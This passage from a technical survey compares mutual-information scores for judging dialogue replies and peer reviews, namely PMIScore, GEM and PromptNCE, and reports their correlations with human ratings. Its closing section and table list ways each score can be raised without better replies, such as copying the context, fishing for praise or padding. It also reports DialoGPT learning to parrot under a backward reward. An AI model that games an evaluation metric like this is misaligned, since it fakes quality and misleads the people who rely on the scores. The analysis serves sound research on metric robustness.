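For real dialogue, Guo and colleagues trained on 3,000 pairs in each language and compared the scores with human ratings of 375 English and 1,589 Chinese pairs. The table gives rank correlations, averaged over six embedding models. InfoNCE trains the network to pick the real reply from a list, KDE estimates the probabilities of embeddings directly, and MEEP prompts a language model to rate engagement.

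| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PMIScore | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| MINE | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| InfoNCE | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| KDE | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| MEEP | 0.13 | 0.11 |

PMIScore has the highest average, but only slightly above MINE's. The choice of embedding model matters more than the choice between these two losses, since PMIScore's English results range from 0.29 to 0.48 across the six models. KDE did better in English with two of them.

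The human ratings measure relevance, while the paper's claim is about engagement. "I know how you feel" is a relevant answer to someone whose presentation went badly, so raters could reasonably score it highly, but its PMI should be near zero. A score that measured engagement correctly could therefore do worse on this test. The prompt that produces the embeddings is also about relevance, which may help the score match these ratings. The results are moderate evidence that PMIScore detects relevant replies, but they don't show that it detects engaging ones.

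#### Copied replies

Guo and colleagues also claim that a reply that merely copies the context has a low PMI because it adds no new information. They don't test this, and the formula points the other way. PMI measures the information that the context and the reply share, and a copy shares nearly all of it. With the earlier probabilities for a copy of "How old are you?",

PMI = log 0.9 − log 0.001 = 6.80

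"Twenty-five" has only 3.69. The parroting that DialoGPT learned from a backward reward is practical evidence for the same point.

A copy has a low PMI only if people repeat a message less often just after hearing it than at other times. For a network trained on 3,000 pairs, a copy's score probably depends more on which mismatched pairs were used in training than on PMI. Mismatched replies taken from the same conversation can include lines already in the context, so training may lower the network's scores for exact repeats. Fedorenko and colleagues deliberately trained for this by using contexts as examples of wrong replies. Scoring a few hundred copies and close paraphrases would show whether PMIScore gives copies a low score.

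### GEM: predicting someone else's answer

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, use mutual information to score long texts such as reviews of scientific papers. Their measure, GEM, compares a review X with another person's review Y of the same paper:

GEM(X, Y) = log p(Y|X) − log p(Y)

A language model supplies both probabilities. A generic review, which asks for more experiments and clearer writing, hardly helps predict what another reviewer wrote, so it scores low. The second review, which serves as the reference, doesn't have to be good, but it has to contain some human judgement. If every reference came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o could unfairly get the highest score.

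Two reviews can also resemble each other in style or topic. GPT-4o therefore first rewrites both in a uniform style. A variant called GEM-S also conditions both probabilities on the paper's abstract, so information already in the abstract does not raise a review's score.

Xu and colleagues tested the measure on about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals, which an instructor had graded A, B or C.

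| | Rank correlation with the grades |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 |
| GEM, without rewriting | 0.30 |
| GEM | 0.43 |
| GEM-S | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.54 |

The judge came closest to the instructor but was easier to fool. Xu and colleagues next altered human reviews of 300 papers from a machine-learning conference and measured the change in scores in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as a judge | GEM | GEM-S |
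|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Let GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add fixed, meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge gave higher scores to reviews by a language model given only the abstract than to reviews by people who had the whole paper. GEM-S penalized the abstract-only reviews the most, as its formula would suggest. Padding and rephrasing raised the judge's scores but did not raise either GEM score.

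Parroting may also raise GEM scores. Several large models outscored human reviewers on GEM and GEM-S, and Xu and colleagues suspect that these models repeat strengths and weaknesses already stated in the paper under review. When they conditioned both probabilities on a summary of those points, human reviewers scored highest. Conditioning on the source can thus remove the reward for copying it, but conditioning on the whole paper would leave nothing to measure, because the method assumes that two reviews are related only through the paper.

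### PromptNCE: asking for probabilities

GEM requires a model's probability for every token, which users of commercial models often can't get. Woodrow and Piech's PromptNCE requires only the model's written answers. For a cue word such as SHOVE, the prompt lists the real response and four others, and the model estimates how likely people are to give each one. The prompt also includes an entry called OTHER for everything not listed. Without it, the probabilities of the five listed words would have to add up to 100%, although those words are only 0.05% of the 10,469 responses in the data.

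The table shows how well the estimates rank p(T|S), before any subtraction.

| | Word association | Emotions in Reddit comments | Relation between two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| List without OTHER | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Question about one response only | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PromptNCE | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| GEM with a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

OTHER helps most when the list covers little of what people could say, as it would in open conversation. It makes no difference in the last column, where the prompt lists all three possible labels.

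A second prompt asks for the prior probability of the response, which is the weaker of the two estimates. When Woodrow and Piech replaced it with the true frequencies in the word-association data, the correlation with true PMI rose from 0.70 to 0.88. Averaging repeated answers doesn't help much. In a test of p(T|S) on 50 word pairs, ten runs of GPT-5.2 agreed closely with each other (0.86) but much less with the human data (0.43), and their average agreed with the human data about as well (0.44).

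Woodrow and Piech also tested whether the estimates can detect generic text. A teacher wrote short summaries of what 100 programming students understood, each based on four versions of the student's code. A good summary should help distinguish that student's code from other students' code. Woodrow and Piech compared each of the teacher's summaries with a generic one that could describe any student. The table shows how often each method scored the teacher's summary higher, where chance is 50%.

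| | Code the summary describes | Code written later |
|---|---|---|
| PromptNCE | 88.0% | 73.5% |
| List without OTHER | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| GEM with an 8-billion-parameter model | 27.3% | 18.4% |

GEM estimates mutual information, but it usually scored the generic summary higher. The small model must have assigned the code a higher probability after the generic summary, because the code's general probability is the same for both summaries and cancels out. GEM was designed to compare one review with another, and predicting code from a description is a different task. Still, a correct formula for mutual information can give generic text a higher score if the model estimates the probabilities badly.

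Backward scores, including FLIP, rely on the same cancellation when they compare replies to one context.

### What the scores need and how to exploit them

The scores require different inputs, and each can easily be raised without improving the replies. The researchers mention some of these weaknesses, and others follow from the formulas.

| | What it needs | How to raise it without better replies |
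|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Only the replies | Write less, or use random words |
| BLEU | Human replies to the same contexts | Use typical wording |
| Sensibleness and specificity | Several human raters per reply | Add details that raters won't check |
| FED, with or without C-PMI | A dialogue model's probabilities and hand-written remarks | Fish for praise |
| PMIScore | A few thousand real pairs and an embedding model | Stay on topic, or perhaps copy the context |
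| GEM | Another person's answer and a model's probabilities | Repeat what any reader of the source would repeat |
| PromptNCE | A model that answers prompts, a list of candidates and a few examples | Include identifying details, useful or not |

A score that correlates highly with human ratings can still be exploitable, because the rated replies usually come from systems that weren't optimized to raise it. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) tested learned scores on degenerate replies that people easily recognise as bad, and none of the scores detected them. According to *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), using such a score as the reward in reinforcement learning produces poor replies that score highly.

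Scores trained on mismatched pairs have a further weakness, because a reply from a random conversation is usually easy to reject. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) tested learned scores that were very good at rejecting random replies, but they accepted most of the irrelevant replies that people wrote to fool them. PMIScore's main training signal is similar, although its mismatched replies from the same conversation should make it somewhat harder to fool. Guo and colleagues plan to use PMIScore as a reward for training dialogue systems, which would reward a system for producing irrelevant replies that PMIScore wrongly accepts.
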